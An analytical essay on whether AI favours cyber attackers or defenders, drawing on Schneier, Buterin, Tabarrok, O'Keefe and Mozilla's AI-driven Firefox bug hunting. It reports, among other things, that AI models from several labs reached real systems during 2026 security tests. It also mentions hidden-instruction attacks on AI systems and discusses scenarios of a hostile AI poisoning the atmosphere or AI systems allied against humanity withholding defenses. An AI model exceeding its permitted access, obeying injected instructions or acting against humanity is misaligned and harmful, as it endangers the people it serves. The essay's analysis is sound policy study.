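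By April 2026, when *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* appeared, Schneier's optimism had become conditional. AI systems had become much better at finding and exploiting flaws, but the code they wrote was generally full of vulnerabilities. He thinks defenders would gain an enormous advantage if AI learned to write secure code reliably. He is less sure that AI will repair flaws as easily as it finds them, since a repair must not break the rest of the system.

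### Access, cooperation and design

Whatever tools they use, defenders have full access to their own systems, as Slayton describes, which for a software maker includes the source code. Schneier expects AI to become good enough to find flaws in a commercial product without its source code, which may erode part of this advantage. AI could also add to the advantage by writing a program for a single user on demand, since attackers would usually have no copy to study. If the user deleted the program after an hour, its flaws would disappear too.

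Defenders can also cooperate openly, for example by publishing what they find, sharing costs and calling the police. Cooperation gives them the economy of scale that attackers already have. Suppose a thorough search of a widely used program for flaws costs 1 million dollars. An attacker that pays for the search can use what it finds against all 100 companies that use the program. If the companies share the cost, each pays 10,000 dollars. Otherwise, each has to spend the full million or go without.

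Defenders may benefit even more from being able to choose a system's design. Google reported in 2020 that about 70 percent of the serious security bugs in its Chrome browser were errors in handling memory. Some programming languages rule out most such errors, so a developer who switches to one removes thousands of possible flaws without having to find them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gives other examples in *My techno-optimism* (2023). Phones now contain a secure chip that can protect secrets even if an attacker controls the rest of the phone. Many applications run inside a web browser, which limits the files they can read.

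Buterin cites cryptocurrency as evidence that such measures work. Anyone who can break into the right wallets can anonymously steal from a pool of hundreds of billions of dollars, yet most of it has stayed safe for more than a decade. This is good evidence that careful defenders can protect very attractive targets, but weaker evidence about everyone else, because owners of large sums take unusual care. Thieves also bypass strong defenses. In February 2025 they took about 1.5 billion dollars from the exchange Bybit without breaking any cryptography, by tampering with the web page its staff used to approve transfers.

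### What a formal proof guarantees

The most ambitious design choice is to prove mathematically that a program does what it should. Testing can only sample a program's behavior. A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion pairs of inputs, and a computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to try them all. A formal proof covers every pair. Engineers write a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do, and prove that the code always meets it. A separate program checks each step of the proof.

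In *ML accelerates the cyber arms race* (2022), Gernot Heiser, a computer scientist who blogs as microkerneldude, argues for building critical systems that engineers can prove secure from the start. He worked on the best-known example of such a system. He expected machine learning to help attackers more than defenders, even if it sped up the search for flaws equally for both, because people would still have to write, test and install the repairs. He thought finding flaws faster would at best delay the defenders' defeat. AI has since begun to write repairs too, which weakens his premise, although installing them still takes time.

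Heiser's example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that about 8,700 lines of its code meet their specification. While working on the proof, they found more than a hundred defects that testing had missed. If the proof's assumptions hold, no input can crash the kernel or make it overwrite the wrong part of memory.

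The guarantee holds only if the proof's assumptions do. The original proof assumed that the processor worked as described and that the compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions, made no mistakes. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. But in 2018 researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown, two weaknesses in common processors that let one program infer another's secrets from tiny differences in timing. A proof that covers only what a processor computes, and not how long it takes, cannot rule out such an attack.

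The specification can also be wrong. Suppose a bank proves that its program always subtracts the amount of a transfer from the sender's account and adds it to the recipient's. A thief sends a victim minus 100 dollars. The program meets its specification, but the thief gains 100 dollars at the victim's expense because nobody specified that the amount had to be positive. A proof also doesn't prevent an employee from giving away a password.

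The labor required has been the main limit on formal verification. The seL4 proof took roughly 20 person-years, including the tools. At the same rate per line, a program with 10 million lines would take about 23,000 person-years. Greater intelligence clearly could favor defense here, because nobody has to trust the AI that writes a proof. The checking program accepts only valid steps, so a proof that is wrong, by mistake or by design, fails. Attackers gain little from the same ability, because they can't find flaws that the proof has ruled out. They would have to attack the assumptions, the specification or the people instead.

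### Observations that would count against a defensive long run

Schneier predicts that attackers will benefit first, so a rise in breaches over the next few years would not refute him. His claim is testable because he gives a timeframe, "a decade or so." By then, programs written with the best tools and updated regularly should be much harder to break into than they are now, even if old devices are not.

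This view would be much less plausible if each new generation of tools kept finding as many serious flaws as the last in programs that developers had already cleaned, because the number of possible flaws would then be growing as fast as anyone could remove them. It would also be less plausible if attackers turned the defenders' own AI against them. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page that an AI system reads and then obeys, and Schneier says it is unclear whether anyone will ever solve this problem.

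He also expects attackers to turn to deceiving people and stealing passwords as software improves. If losses from those attacks grew to replace losses from software flaws, his view would hold for software but not for security as a whole.

In 2015, the exploit broker Zerodium offered $1 million for a way to take over an iPhone remotely, and in 2019 it offered $2 million. The rise suggests that phones became harder to attack while computing became cheaper, although more demand from governments would also raise the price.

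### Choosing defensive technologies first

Schneier argues about what AI will probably do to security, and Buterin adds that people can influence the result by choosing what to invent first. He calls his program d/acc, where the "d" stands for defense, decentralization, democracy and differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. d/acc is the best-known version of the approach that The Course Correct criticizes. It borrows from the older idea of differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

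Buterin wants defense to be easy both because it saves lives and because he thinks it permits better government. He argues that Switzerland can leave a great deal of power to its provinces because its mountains make it hard to invade, a protection that people on the open Eurasian steppe lacked. When defense is weak, citizens need a strong ruler to protect them. Similarly, an insecure internet gives governments a reason to monitor everyone on it. Geography is not decisive, though, since Afghanistan is also mountainous and very hard to conquer but has not become a liberal democracy.

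Buterin divides defensive technology into four areas.

| Area | What it protects against | Examples he gives |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | War and the collapse of supply chains | Missile defense, satellite internet, ways of living without long supply lines |
| Biological | Natural and artificial pandemics | Air filtering, ultraviolet light that disinfects air, testing of wastewater, fast vaccines |
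| Cyber | Attacks in which people easily agree who the attacker is | Secure chips, hardened operating systems, cryptographic proofs of identity |
| Information | Scams and falsehoods, where people may disagree about who the attacker is | Community Notes, which adds corrections to social media posts when users with opposing politics approve them |

Some technologies in the table are useless for attack. Filtering the air in schools, for example, threatens nobody, so it is the kind of protection Jervis considered ideal. Missile defense is less clearly defensive, because it can shield a country that attacks first from retaliation.

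Buterin uses environmental history to support the claim that societies can choose. London's smog was deadly in 1952, but the city's air has since become far cleaner. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it in the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels became cheap after decades of deliberate research and subsidy. In each case people had to act, because the market alone would not have solved the problem. But these problems developed slowly enough for people to see the damage and respond, which might not be true of a new pathogen.

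Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, points out that Buterin does not say which changes to markets would steer invention toward defense. This is a serious gap because safety is a public good. People benefit from it whether or not they pay, so companies supply too little of it. For example, everyone can agree that clean indoor air is desirable and still wait for someone else to buy the filters.

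Buterin (2025), in *d/acc: one year later*, suggests making people legally liable when AI causes harm, including the owners of computers that a hostile AI takes over during an attack. Every hospital and power company would then have a financial reason to secure its machines. But this liability would also punish victims, and those with the least money for security would be the most exposed. To fund public goods, he proposes a system in which jurors answer small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. Competing AI models fill in the thousands of comparisons that the jurors have no time for, and the answers of the models that agree best with the jurors determine who gets the money.

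The strongest objection Buterin received came from some AI safety researchers, who told him that his plan would work if humanity had fifty years, but that superintelligence might be only about six years away. Accelerating protections would then not be enough, and governments would also have to slow down the dangerous work. Buterin partly agrees. If legal liability proves too weak, he would support designing industrial AI chips to stop working unless three international bodies sign a permit every week. In an emergency, these bodies could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. He sees this as a way to buy time, because in five years a laptop may be able to do what needs a supercomputer today.

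Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, applies this view to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In one of its endings, an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Buterin objects that the scenario also implies cures for cancer and aging by 2029, and that a world with such medicine should be far better protected against disease than today's. He therefore asks what happens if both attackers and defenders get the new capabilities.

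A commenter in the forum discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* replies that all the best AI systems in the scenario are allied against humanity. Defensive inventions would have to come from those same systems, which could withhold them or make poor versions. Buterin's argument therefore needs several independent AI systems, at least some of which are on humanity's side. The commenter adds that having many companies might not provide this independence if they all train their systems in similar ways on similar data.

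### Tabarrok's case that the balance rarely moves

Buterin assumes that technology can shift the balance toward offense or defense. In *The Future of Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Schneier (2021) reported a forecast that machine learning would favor neither side overall, though it might make particular strategies more attractive. In 2023, Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technological progress, made the much broader argument that there is little historical evidence of large changes in the offense-defense balance, even during technological revolutions.

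Tabarrok's main example is computing, which has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s. Viruses and ransomware have been a persistent nuisance over that time, but they have never endangered a large part of the online economy. Someone in the 1970s might have expected security to collapse if told that any criminal would one day carry more computing power than IBM had ever produced. American military spending on cybersecurity grew by about 4 percent a year from 1980 to 2020, which Tabarrok says roughly matches the growth of the economy plus the growth in its online share.

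Tabarrok finds the same stability elsewhere. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a million times without any visible change in biological attacks. His longest series is the share of the world's population killed in war each year from 1400 to 2013, which varies greatly but shows almost no long-run trend. Death rates were similar in 1640, when people fought with swords and horses, and in 1940, when they fought with tanks and aircraft. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance has to explain why it would differ from earlier technologies.

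The computing example is strong evidence against the idea that cheaper tools automatically favor attackers. It is weaker evidence that the balance did not change, because defenders may have spent more to keep the damage constant. In the gradual contest A / (A + 3D), an attacker who matches the defender's spending has a 25 percent chance of success. Suppose a new technology halves the defender's advantage, changing the formula to A / (A + 1.5D). If the defender doubles its spending in response, the chance is still 25 percent, so the success rate alone would not reveal that the balance had moved sharply toward attack. Tabarrok's spending figures partly address this problem, but they cover only one government's military and omit what attackers spent.

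He offers a tentative explanation for stability. Most attackers are also defenders, since an invader has to hold the land it takes and a hacker has to protect his own computers. A technology that makes attacking easier therefore makes each side both more dangerous and more exposed, and their relative power changes little. This may be right about relative power, but the amount of harm could still rise. Jervis and Van Evera expect more wars between states that are both dangerous and exposed.

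### What deaths in war can measure

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied in 2024 that deaths in war do not measure the offense-defense balance. The balance is usually between two opponents, whereas the death rate covers the whole world. In addition, an offensive advantage may cause more wars, but a defensive advantage can make wars longer and bloodier, as it did between 1914 and 1918. The death rate could therefore stay flat even if attacking became much easier or harder.

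O'Keefe suggests looking at territory. Russia, Canada, China and the United States together control about 30 percent of the world's land, and he is 99 percent confident that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago controlled far less than 1 percent. This does show a long-run trend in the history of conflict. But large states also depend on roads, writing and tax collection, which help a government hold land as well as take it, so the growth of states doesn't separate out how easy it is to attack any better than deaths do.

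O'Keefe also argued that the worst wars have become deadlier. In Tabarrok's data, no war before 1600 killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people in the world, but several wars a century did afterward. A reader replied that a few enormous wars dominate such figures, so an apparent rise can easily be chance. O'Keefe wrote that this reply had moved him significantly away from the argument. Another reader suggested that wars now involve more of the world at once. By one estimate, the English Civil War killed about 4.5 percent of the population, but it barely affects the global death rate.

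The same uncertainty weakens Tabarrok's evidence. Aaron Clauset, who studies the statistics of war, estimated in 2018 that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before anyone could distinguish it from luck. If the data are too noisy to confirm a change as striking as this one, the lack of a visible trend is weak evidence that nothing changed.

O'Keefe's best point is that a temporary advantage can be decisive. In 1453 Ottoman cannons broke through walls that had protected Constantinople for about a thousand years. Engineers then learned to build low, thick fortifications that withstood cannon fire much better, and by Fearon's account the defense was strong again by the seventeenth century. The balance looks fairly stable over three centuries, but the defense recovered too late to save the Byzantine Empire. A brief advantage may even be more dangerous than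 a lasting one, because whoever holds it has a reason to act quickly.

Tabarrok's claim would be in doubt if evenly matched armies began taking territory from each other much faster than before and kept doing so for decades, or if losses from cyberattacks rose steadily as a share of online activity despite steady spending on defense. The most worrying evidence would be small groups causing harm that only governments could cause before. Powerful guns and explosives already let one person kill far more people than was possible in 1640, and a global death rate dominated by wars between states would barely reflect this.

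### An opponent much more capable than people

Tabarrok and O'Keefe were partly arguing about whether humanity could defend itself against a hostile AI, and past wars may be a poor guide to that. Human conquerors usually want habitable land, breathe the same air as their enemies, and know that others will soon copy their weapons, so they have good reasons not to use a weapon they can't defend against. O'Keefe gives the crude example of an AI that poisons the atmosphere. People would need sealed shelters to survive while the AI would need no protection, so Tabarrok's explanation for stability would no longer apply.

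An AI could also keep a weapon secret or build one that people could not understand or operate. O'Keefe adds that history is full of strong states destroying weaker ones. That argument is mostly about unequal power, since the stronger side can win without any change in the offense-defense balance, as Fearon said of Germany's victory in 1940. But people who expect to be the weaker side cannot be reassured by a balance measured at equal investment.

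O'Keefe's example depends on an AI that no longer needs human labor. As long as people run the power stations and make the computer chips, a weapon that destroyed human society would also cut off the AI's supply of both, so the AI would have something to defend.

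## Can defenders find all the weaknesses? The evidence from software

Schneier's hope for a safer long run and Garfinkel and Dafoe's defensive phase both depend on defenders reaching saturation, which in software means finding nearly every flaw. For decades nobody came close. Since early 2026, defenders have used AI to find far more flaws, so software is now the best test of whether saturation is possible.

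### Rescorla's doubts

Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005) questions the common assumption in computer security that finding and repairing a flaw makes everyone safer. Announcing a repair also tells attackers about the flaw, and many machines stay unrepaired for months. If the finder keeps quiet, nothing happens unless an attacker finds the same flaw independently. In that case, secret attacks come first, followed by public ones once the flaw is known.

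Call the damage from public attacks C and the extra damage from secret attacks P. If an attacker would otherwise find the flaw with probability p, then announcing it reduces the expected damage only if

p × (P + C) > C.

Suppose announcing a flaw leads to 100 break-ins, and a period of secret attacks beforehand would add 25. Announcing it then reduces break-ins only if the chance that attackers would otherwise find it themselves is above 80 percent. Rescorla expected secret attacks to do less damage than public ones, because few attackers would know about the flaw.

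To estimate p, he asked whether searching was using up the stock of flaws. If it was, people should find fewer flaws in a program as it gets older. He used a US government index of published vulnerabilities and looked closely at Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. None showed a statistically significant decline in the rate at which flaws were found. He also grouped flaws by the year they first appeared in a program, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

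Rescorla then pooled all 1,391 usable records, a method he knew would exaggerate any decline. The paper gives the resulting half-life of a flaw as about 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another. His fitted curve implies that a given flaw has about a 22 percent chance of being found within a year. Rescorla argued that even if someone always finds the flaw eventually, later damage counts for less than damage now. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, discovery by an attacker would have to do about 12 percent more damage than discovery by a defender before announcing the flaw became worthwhile.

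The weakness in his analysis is that he had no way to measure how much effort went into searching. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and searchers find 10 percent of them, or 100, in the first year. If they work slightly harder in the second year and find 11 percent of the remaining 900, they find 99. The number found each year barely changes, even though the number of remaining flaws is falling.

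Rescorla also assumed that people find flaws in random order. On a mailing list in June 2004, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, others were likely to find the bugs he found. Rescorla (2004) answered that independent rediscovery was an open question that needed more study.

### Two estimates from 2017

Two 2017 studies tried to measure the rediscovery rate, the share of one party's vulnerabilities that another party finds independently in a given time. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, used a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used public bug records for software such as Chrome, Firefox and Android.

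| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr, Schneier and Morris |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | More than 200, held in secret | More than 4,300, reported to software makers |
| What counted as rediscovery | Someone else made the flaw public | More than one person reported the flaw |
| Rediscovered within a year | About 5.7 percent | 15 to 20 percent |

Much of the difference probably comes from who was searching. People who collect exploits for secret use prefer flaws that others are unlikely to notice. Those who report bugs for a reward often race one another to search the same popular products with similar tools. The RAND figure also leaves out flaws that a second attacker found and kept secret, so it is probably too low. The lower rate seems to fit a government with patient specialists better, and the higher rate criminals who use common tools.

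Garfinkel and Dafoe considered the RAND study the most sophisticated so far and thought it supported Rescorla, though not conclusively. If no new flaws appeared, defenders who found 5.7 percent of an attacker's flaws each year would need about 12 years to find half of them, which is the turning point in the zero-day model. At 20 percent a year, they would need about three years. Both are long times for a browser whose developers add code every few weeks.

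### What AI found in Firefox

The most detailed account of AI-assisted searching for security flaws comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla fixed about 20 to 30 flaws a month throughout 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April.

The increase began with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs no one had found*, it found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks of February, 14 of them high-severity. Mozilla then built its own search system, described in its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (May 2026). Each AI agent searches one file and has to produce a test that makes the browser fail. Mozilla's earlier experiments, in which models only read the code, had raised too many false alarms to be useful. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer quoted in TechRadar's *Mozilla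 says Anthropic's Mythos Preview and other AI models helped it identify*, said the new system produces "almost no false positives."

A system using an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

| Source of the flaws fixed in April 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
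| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other AI models in the same system | About 37 |
| Other internal methods, such as feeding the browser huge numbers of odd inputs | About 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

A high rating means that ordinary browsing could trigger the flaw. Mozilla bases the rating on the kind of failure and usually doesn't check whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. Firefox also isolates each website in a separate process, so an attacker generally has to combine several flaws. So not all of the 180 high-severity flaws gave an attacker a way to take over a computer.

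Some of the flaws were 15 or 20 years old, and at least one was in code that people inside and outside Mozilla had already tested extensively. Mozilla also fixed more flaws in April than in all of 2025. This suggests that Rescorla was right about the past, and that decades of searching had found only a small share of the flaws.

Mozilla drew a hopeful conclusion from this in *The zero-days are numbered* (April 2026), saying that defects are finite and that "we can finally find them all." Attackers used to benefit from flaws that a skilled person could find and a machine could not, because an attacker can spend months looking for just one. If machines can find the same flaws cheaply, defenders can afford to look for all of them. It is easy to accept that defects are finite, but it doesn't follow that we can find them all, since there may be some that no current tool will find.

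### What searching and repairing cost

Searching software for flaws has become cheap. In August 2025, DARPA, the US defense research agency, held the final of a contest in which automated systems looked for flaws that the organizers had planted in open-source programs. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws, roughly four in five, and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. The average task cost about 152 dollars. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had run Mythos Preview a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful security, for less than 20,000 dollars in total. The runs produced several dozen findings, including a flaw that was 27 years old.

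Repairs still take a lot of human work. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report from November, says security repairs now take 27 percent of the Firefox team's engineering effort, up from about 10 percent a year earlier. It also says Google's Chrome had a record 429 fixes in June. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned that the surge in discovered vulnerabilities could cause more outages if companies handle it badly, according to the same report.

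Bad reports also waste maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used file-transfer program curl, ended its reward scheme in January 2026. The scheme had paid more than 100,000 dollars for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, but the share of reports that were real had fallen from above 15 percent to below 5 percent in 2025, as people submitted plausible but false reports written by AI. Mozilla kept its scheme but shifted the rewards toward new kinds of findings and the most serious flaws.

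A project with few volunteers may be worse off than Mozilla even if it has the same AI, because Mozilla could test each report automatically before an engineer saw it and had the staff to fix what remained. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave Mozilla their models for free.

### Is the stock shrinking?

If Mozilla were close to finding every weakness, later searches should find far fewer. Its releases are hard to compare, though, because Mozilla changed how it counts flaws. It used to group memory flaws found by its own staff under one public record, called a CVE, and now it publishes a CVE for each flaw. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security.

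A rough comparison is still possible, because Mozilla said how many flaws the groups in Firefox 150 contained, and they add up to 316. According to the Turkish technology site Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi*, Firefox 159 fixed 167 flaws in October, of which 102 came from Mozilla's own staff. That 102 is about a third of 316, but Firefox 159 came out two weeks after the previous version, while Firefox 150 followed the older four-week schedule. Per week, the number fell by about a third, from about 79 to 51.

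A fall of a third after six months could mean that fewer flaws remained, but it could also mean that less effort went into searching. Reports from outside Mozilla rose, which is evidence against a shrinking stock. People outside Mozilla contributed 41 of the flaws it fixed in all of April. In the single October release, OpenAI contributed 41, all of high severity, and independent researchers contributed another 24. Outsiders' tools had also improved, but Mozilla's own searches had clearly missed many flaws.

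None of these figures measures how quickly new code adds flaws. The old flaws in Mozilla's published examples suggest that much of the work so far has been clearing a backlog. Mozilla plans to scan each change before it joins the program, so that only the flaws the scan misses would get in. Its engineers also warn that if AI writes more of the code, programs could become too complex for people to understand, and the difficulty of finding flaws could rise as fast as the tools improve. Repairs can also add flaws, but Rescorla set this possibility aside to give searching the best chance of looking useful.

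The age of newly found flaws would be a better measure than their number of whether defenders are clearing the backlog. If most of the flaws that Mozilla finds in 2027 come from code written that year, the backlog is probably almost gone and the remaining problem is the flaws that new code adds. If many are still ten years old, a substantial backlog remains.

### Do similar models find the same flaws?

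Garfinkel and Dafoe expected automated tools to find the same flaws as each other more often than people do, which would help defenders. The evidence is mixed. In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan ran OpenAI's o3 model 100 times on a section of the Linux kernel that contained a flaw he already knew about. The model found it in 8 runs, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet found it in 3. Heelan also found in o3's output a report of a flaw that was new to him.

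Separate runs of one model can therefore give very different results. If each run has an 8 percent chance of finding a flaw, someone who makes ten runs finds it 57 percent of the time. When an attacker and a defender each make ten runs, the attacker finds it and the defender misses it about 25 percent of the time. With 100 runs each, this happens about once in 4,000 cases. More runs can make two searchers' results almost identical, but only for flaws the model has some chance of finding.

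Running a model repeatedly doesn't help it find flaws that are beyond its ability. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, of which models X and Y can both find 60, only X can find 20, and only Y can find the other 20. A defender who runs X until it finds nothing more, and fixes every flaw it finds, is safe from attackers who use only X, but attackers who use Y can still find 20 flaws. Finding all 100 flaws, or checking that none remain, requires both models.

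Firefox's records suggest that different searchers find different flaws. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model found 81 flaws in a browser that Mozilla was already searching with other companies' models. In Firefox 159, Mozilla's staff are credited with 12 of the 13 flaws that could help an attacker escape the browser's isolation, and OpenAI with none. But the credits show only who reported a flaw, not how often several searchers found the same one.

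The number of flaws found by both of two independent searches would be better evidence of how many remain than the total number found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a later catch. The same method works for flaws. If one search of a program finds 100 flaws, an independent search of the same version finds 80, and 40 are found by both, the estimated total is 200.

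| Flaws found by both searches | Estimated total | Still undiscovered |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 240 |
| 64 | 125 | 9 |

In the first row, the second search found 20 percent of the first one's flaws, so it probably found about 20 percent of all the flaws. Mozilla's system removes duplicates before engineers see them, but Mozilla did not publish how many. Even with that number, an estimate of the total would be too low if the two models were similar, because they would miss the same kinds of flaws and so find many of the same ones.

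### Does a stronger model reopen a program?

The step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview seems to be strong evidence that better models find more flaws. Opus 4.6 found 22 in February, and Mythos Preview found 271 that Mozilla fixed in April. Mozilla reports that a better model improves every stage of its search, including finding flaws, building tests that demonstrate them and explaining their effects.

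The comparison overstates how much the newer model mattered, though. Anthropic's February search lasted two weeks and was not an attempt to find every flaw, and by April Mozilla had a much better search system. Mozilla had also used Opus 4.6 in that system to find many flaws before it got the newer model. To show that a stronger model finds more flaws in a program that looked clean, someone would have to run the older model until it found almost nothing and then switch to the stronger one.

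Mozilla doubts that models will keep finding more flaws for long. It has seen no flaw that an excellent human researcher could not have found, and it argues that people design programs like Firefox in separate parts so that they can reason about them. On this view, the program itself limits what models can find, and they are approaching that limit. The argument is reasonable for well-organized code, but the evidence comes from one browser and a few months of searching. A flaw may also be easy to understand once a model has explained it, yet much harder for a person to find.

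Developers can rule out some flaws by design, so that no model can find them. Outside researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox by the same route, and Mozilla changed the design to block that route instead of repairing each case. Mozilla later found in its logs that models had tried the route many times and failed.

### The zero-day model with new flaws

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's zero-day model, no new flaws appear, so any defender who keeps searching eventually finds them all. Suppose instead that a program starts with 10 flaws and gains 2 more before each later round. At the end of each round, the defender repairs every flaw it has found. The model's other assumptions stay the same.

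| Effort on each side | Attacker's zero-days, round 1 | Round 4 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

The defender reaches saturation only if it finds flaws faster than new ones arrive. At an effort of 2, it only keeps up, and the stock of flaws stays at 10. At an effort of 3, the defender reaches saturation in the eighth round, and at 5 in the third. Raising both sides' effort helps the attacker in the first round but ends its success sooner. The table counts only the flaws the attacker finds in each round, so an attacker who also keeps flaws from earlier rounds would do better in the first two rows.

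This version favors defenders too much because it assumes the last flaw is as easy to find as the first. In a less favorable version, the defender finds a fixed share, d, of the flaws present each month. If g new flaws arrive each month, the number left after each search settles at g(1 − d)/d. With 20 new flaws a month, the results are as follows.

| Share each side finds in a month | Flaws left after the defender's search | Of these, found by the attacker |
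|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 80 | 16 |
| 50 percent | 20 | 10 |
| 80 percent | 5 | 4 |
| 95 percent | 1.05 | 1 |
| 99 percent | 0.2 | 0.2 |

To keep the average number of flaws below one, the defender has to find more than 95 percent of the flaws present each month. The systems in the DARPA contest together found roughly 80 percent of the planted flaws, which may have been easier to find than real ones. Reducing the number of new flaws helps in proportion, so a scan that stops half of them before release halves every number in the table.

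Better tools on both sides help the defender at every level in this table because it shows only long-run results. The defender can be worse off during the transition. Suppose both sides have long found 2 percent of flaws a month, so about 1,000 are present, and the attacker finds about 20 usable ones each month. A new tool raises both shares to 20 percent. The attacker finds 160 usable flaws in the first month and about 28 a month after a year. The number drops below its old level after about a year and a half. This pattern is offensive-then-defensive scaling over time, and Firefox's 423 fixes in one month look like the start of such a period.

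Stronger models can restore the attacker's gains. Suppose both sides find 95 percent of visible flaws each month, and every four months a new model makes another 200 old flaws visible to both at once. The attacker then finds about 10 usable flaws in the month a new model arrives, on top of the usual one. The attacker's average rises from 1 a month to about 3.5. Saturation would last only until the next model, unless Mozilla is right that the supply of hidden flaws runs out.

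However, defenders may not need to find nearly all the flaws everywhere. An attacker on Firefox usually needs at least one flaw in the code that displays web pages and another that escapes the isolation around it. If the attacker has an average of 1 usable flaw of the first kind and 0.2 of the second, and the flaws occur independently, it has at least one of each only about 11 percent of the time. Finding nearly all the flaws in the small part of the program that enforces the isolation may be enough, and that part is much easier to cover than the whole browser.

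## Do defenders get and use new capabilities as fast as attackers?

Mozilla could fix hundreds of old flaws in Firefox because it had early access to a very capable AI model and enough engineers to act on the results. Most organizations have neither. This is a problem for arguments about rising investment that rely on Garfinkel and Dafoe's scaling measures, which hold the ratio between the two sides' efforts fixed. In their ten-vulnerability model, a tool that raises effort from 2 to 8 leaves the attacker with the same 1.6 expected zero-days if both sides use it, but quadruples that number to 6.4 for as long as only the attacker does.

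### Technical problems and organizational problems

In September 2026 Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that defenders cannot use AI agents as freely as attackers can. His NCSC post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, opens with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that every problem in attack is technical and every problem in defense is political. "Political" here refers to the politics inside an organization, such as who may approve a change and who takes the blame if it goes wrong.

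Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, describes the argument that automated tools suit attackers better because they do well when they can tell whether they have succeeded. An exploit either works or doesn't, while defensive work often has no such clear test. Defenders also act on the live systems they are trying to protect, so a bad patch can take down the network connection that staff use to work from home. A person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon adds that some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's IT and a botched defense that does the same.

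The same error rate can be tolerable for an attacker and unacceptable for a defender. Suppose an AI agent completes 90 percent of its tasks correctly. An attacker who uses it against 1,000 companies fails about 100 times and loses almost nothing. A company that lets it make 1,000 changes to its own network gets about 100 mistakes, a few of which may halt its operations.

Chismon's argument is strongest for work on live systems. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the NCSC accepts that defenders can safely use attackers' techniques in some settings, such as testing an application before it goes live and reporting the flaws to its developers. Mozilla's search was work of this kind. The argument therefore has little bearing on whether software makers can find flaws, but much more on how quickly their customers can install fixes and respond to intruders.

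Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that attackers cannot simply let an agent loose either. In Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders*, he says they have to avoid attribution and keep the agent from creating evidence. If it scans the wrong target or exposes its operator, the operator may go to prison, whereas an engineer whose AI breaks a connection usually faces an outage review. This is a real constraint, and agents do stray. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. But the threat of arrest matters much less to attackers who work for a hostile government or live in a country that does not pursue hackers who attack foreigners.

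Krell and Chismon largely agree on what defenders should do. Krell suggests that companies approve certain low-risk, reversible actions in advance and have a person approve the rest. The NCSC offers a framework for judging the risk of an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The lowest-risk tasks mostly involve advising a person, such as summarizing reports about threats.

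Moving beyond such tasks requires better ways to show that an action is safe. Chismon asks, for example, whether AI could analyze traffic logs and prove that a company knows every route its clients use to connect. If it could, the company could close all the others without fear of cutting anyone off. This seems the most promising answer to his own argument, because it would turn an organizational problem into a technical one.

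Organizations also need the capacity to act on what AI finds. Britain plans to defend critical infrastructure with AI agents under a plan called Cyber Shield. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asks whether anyone will resolve the findings of a large-scale vulnerability scanner or whether they will "disappear into the abyss". Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years* reports that the British intelligence agency GCHQ plans to have Cyber Shield running within five years. But in June 2026, GCHQ and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that frontier AI could transform attack and defense within months.

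### Organizations that lag

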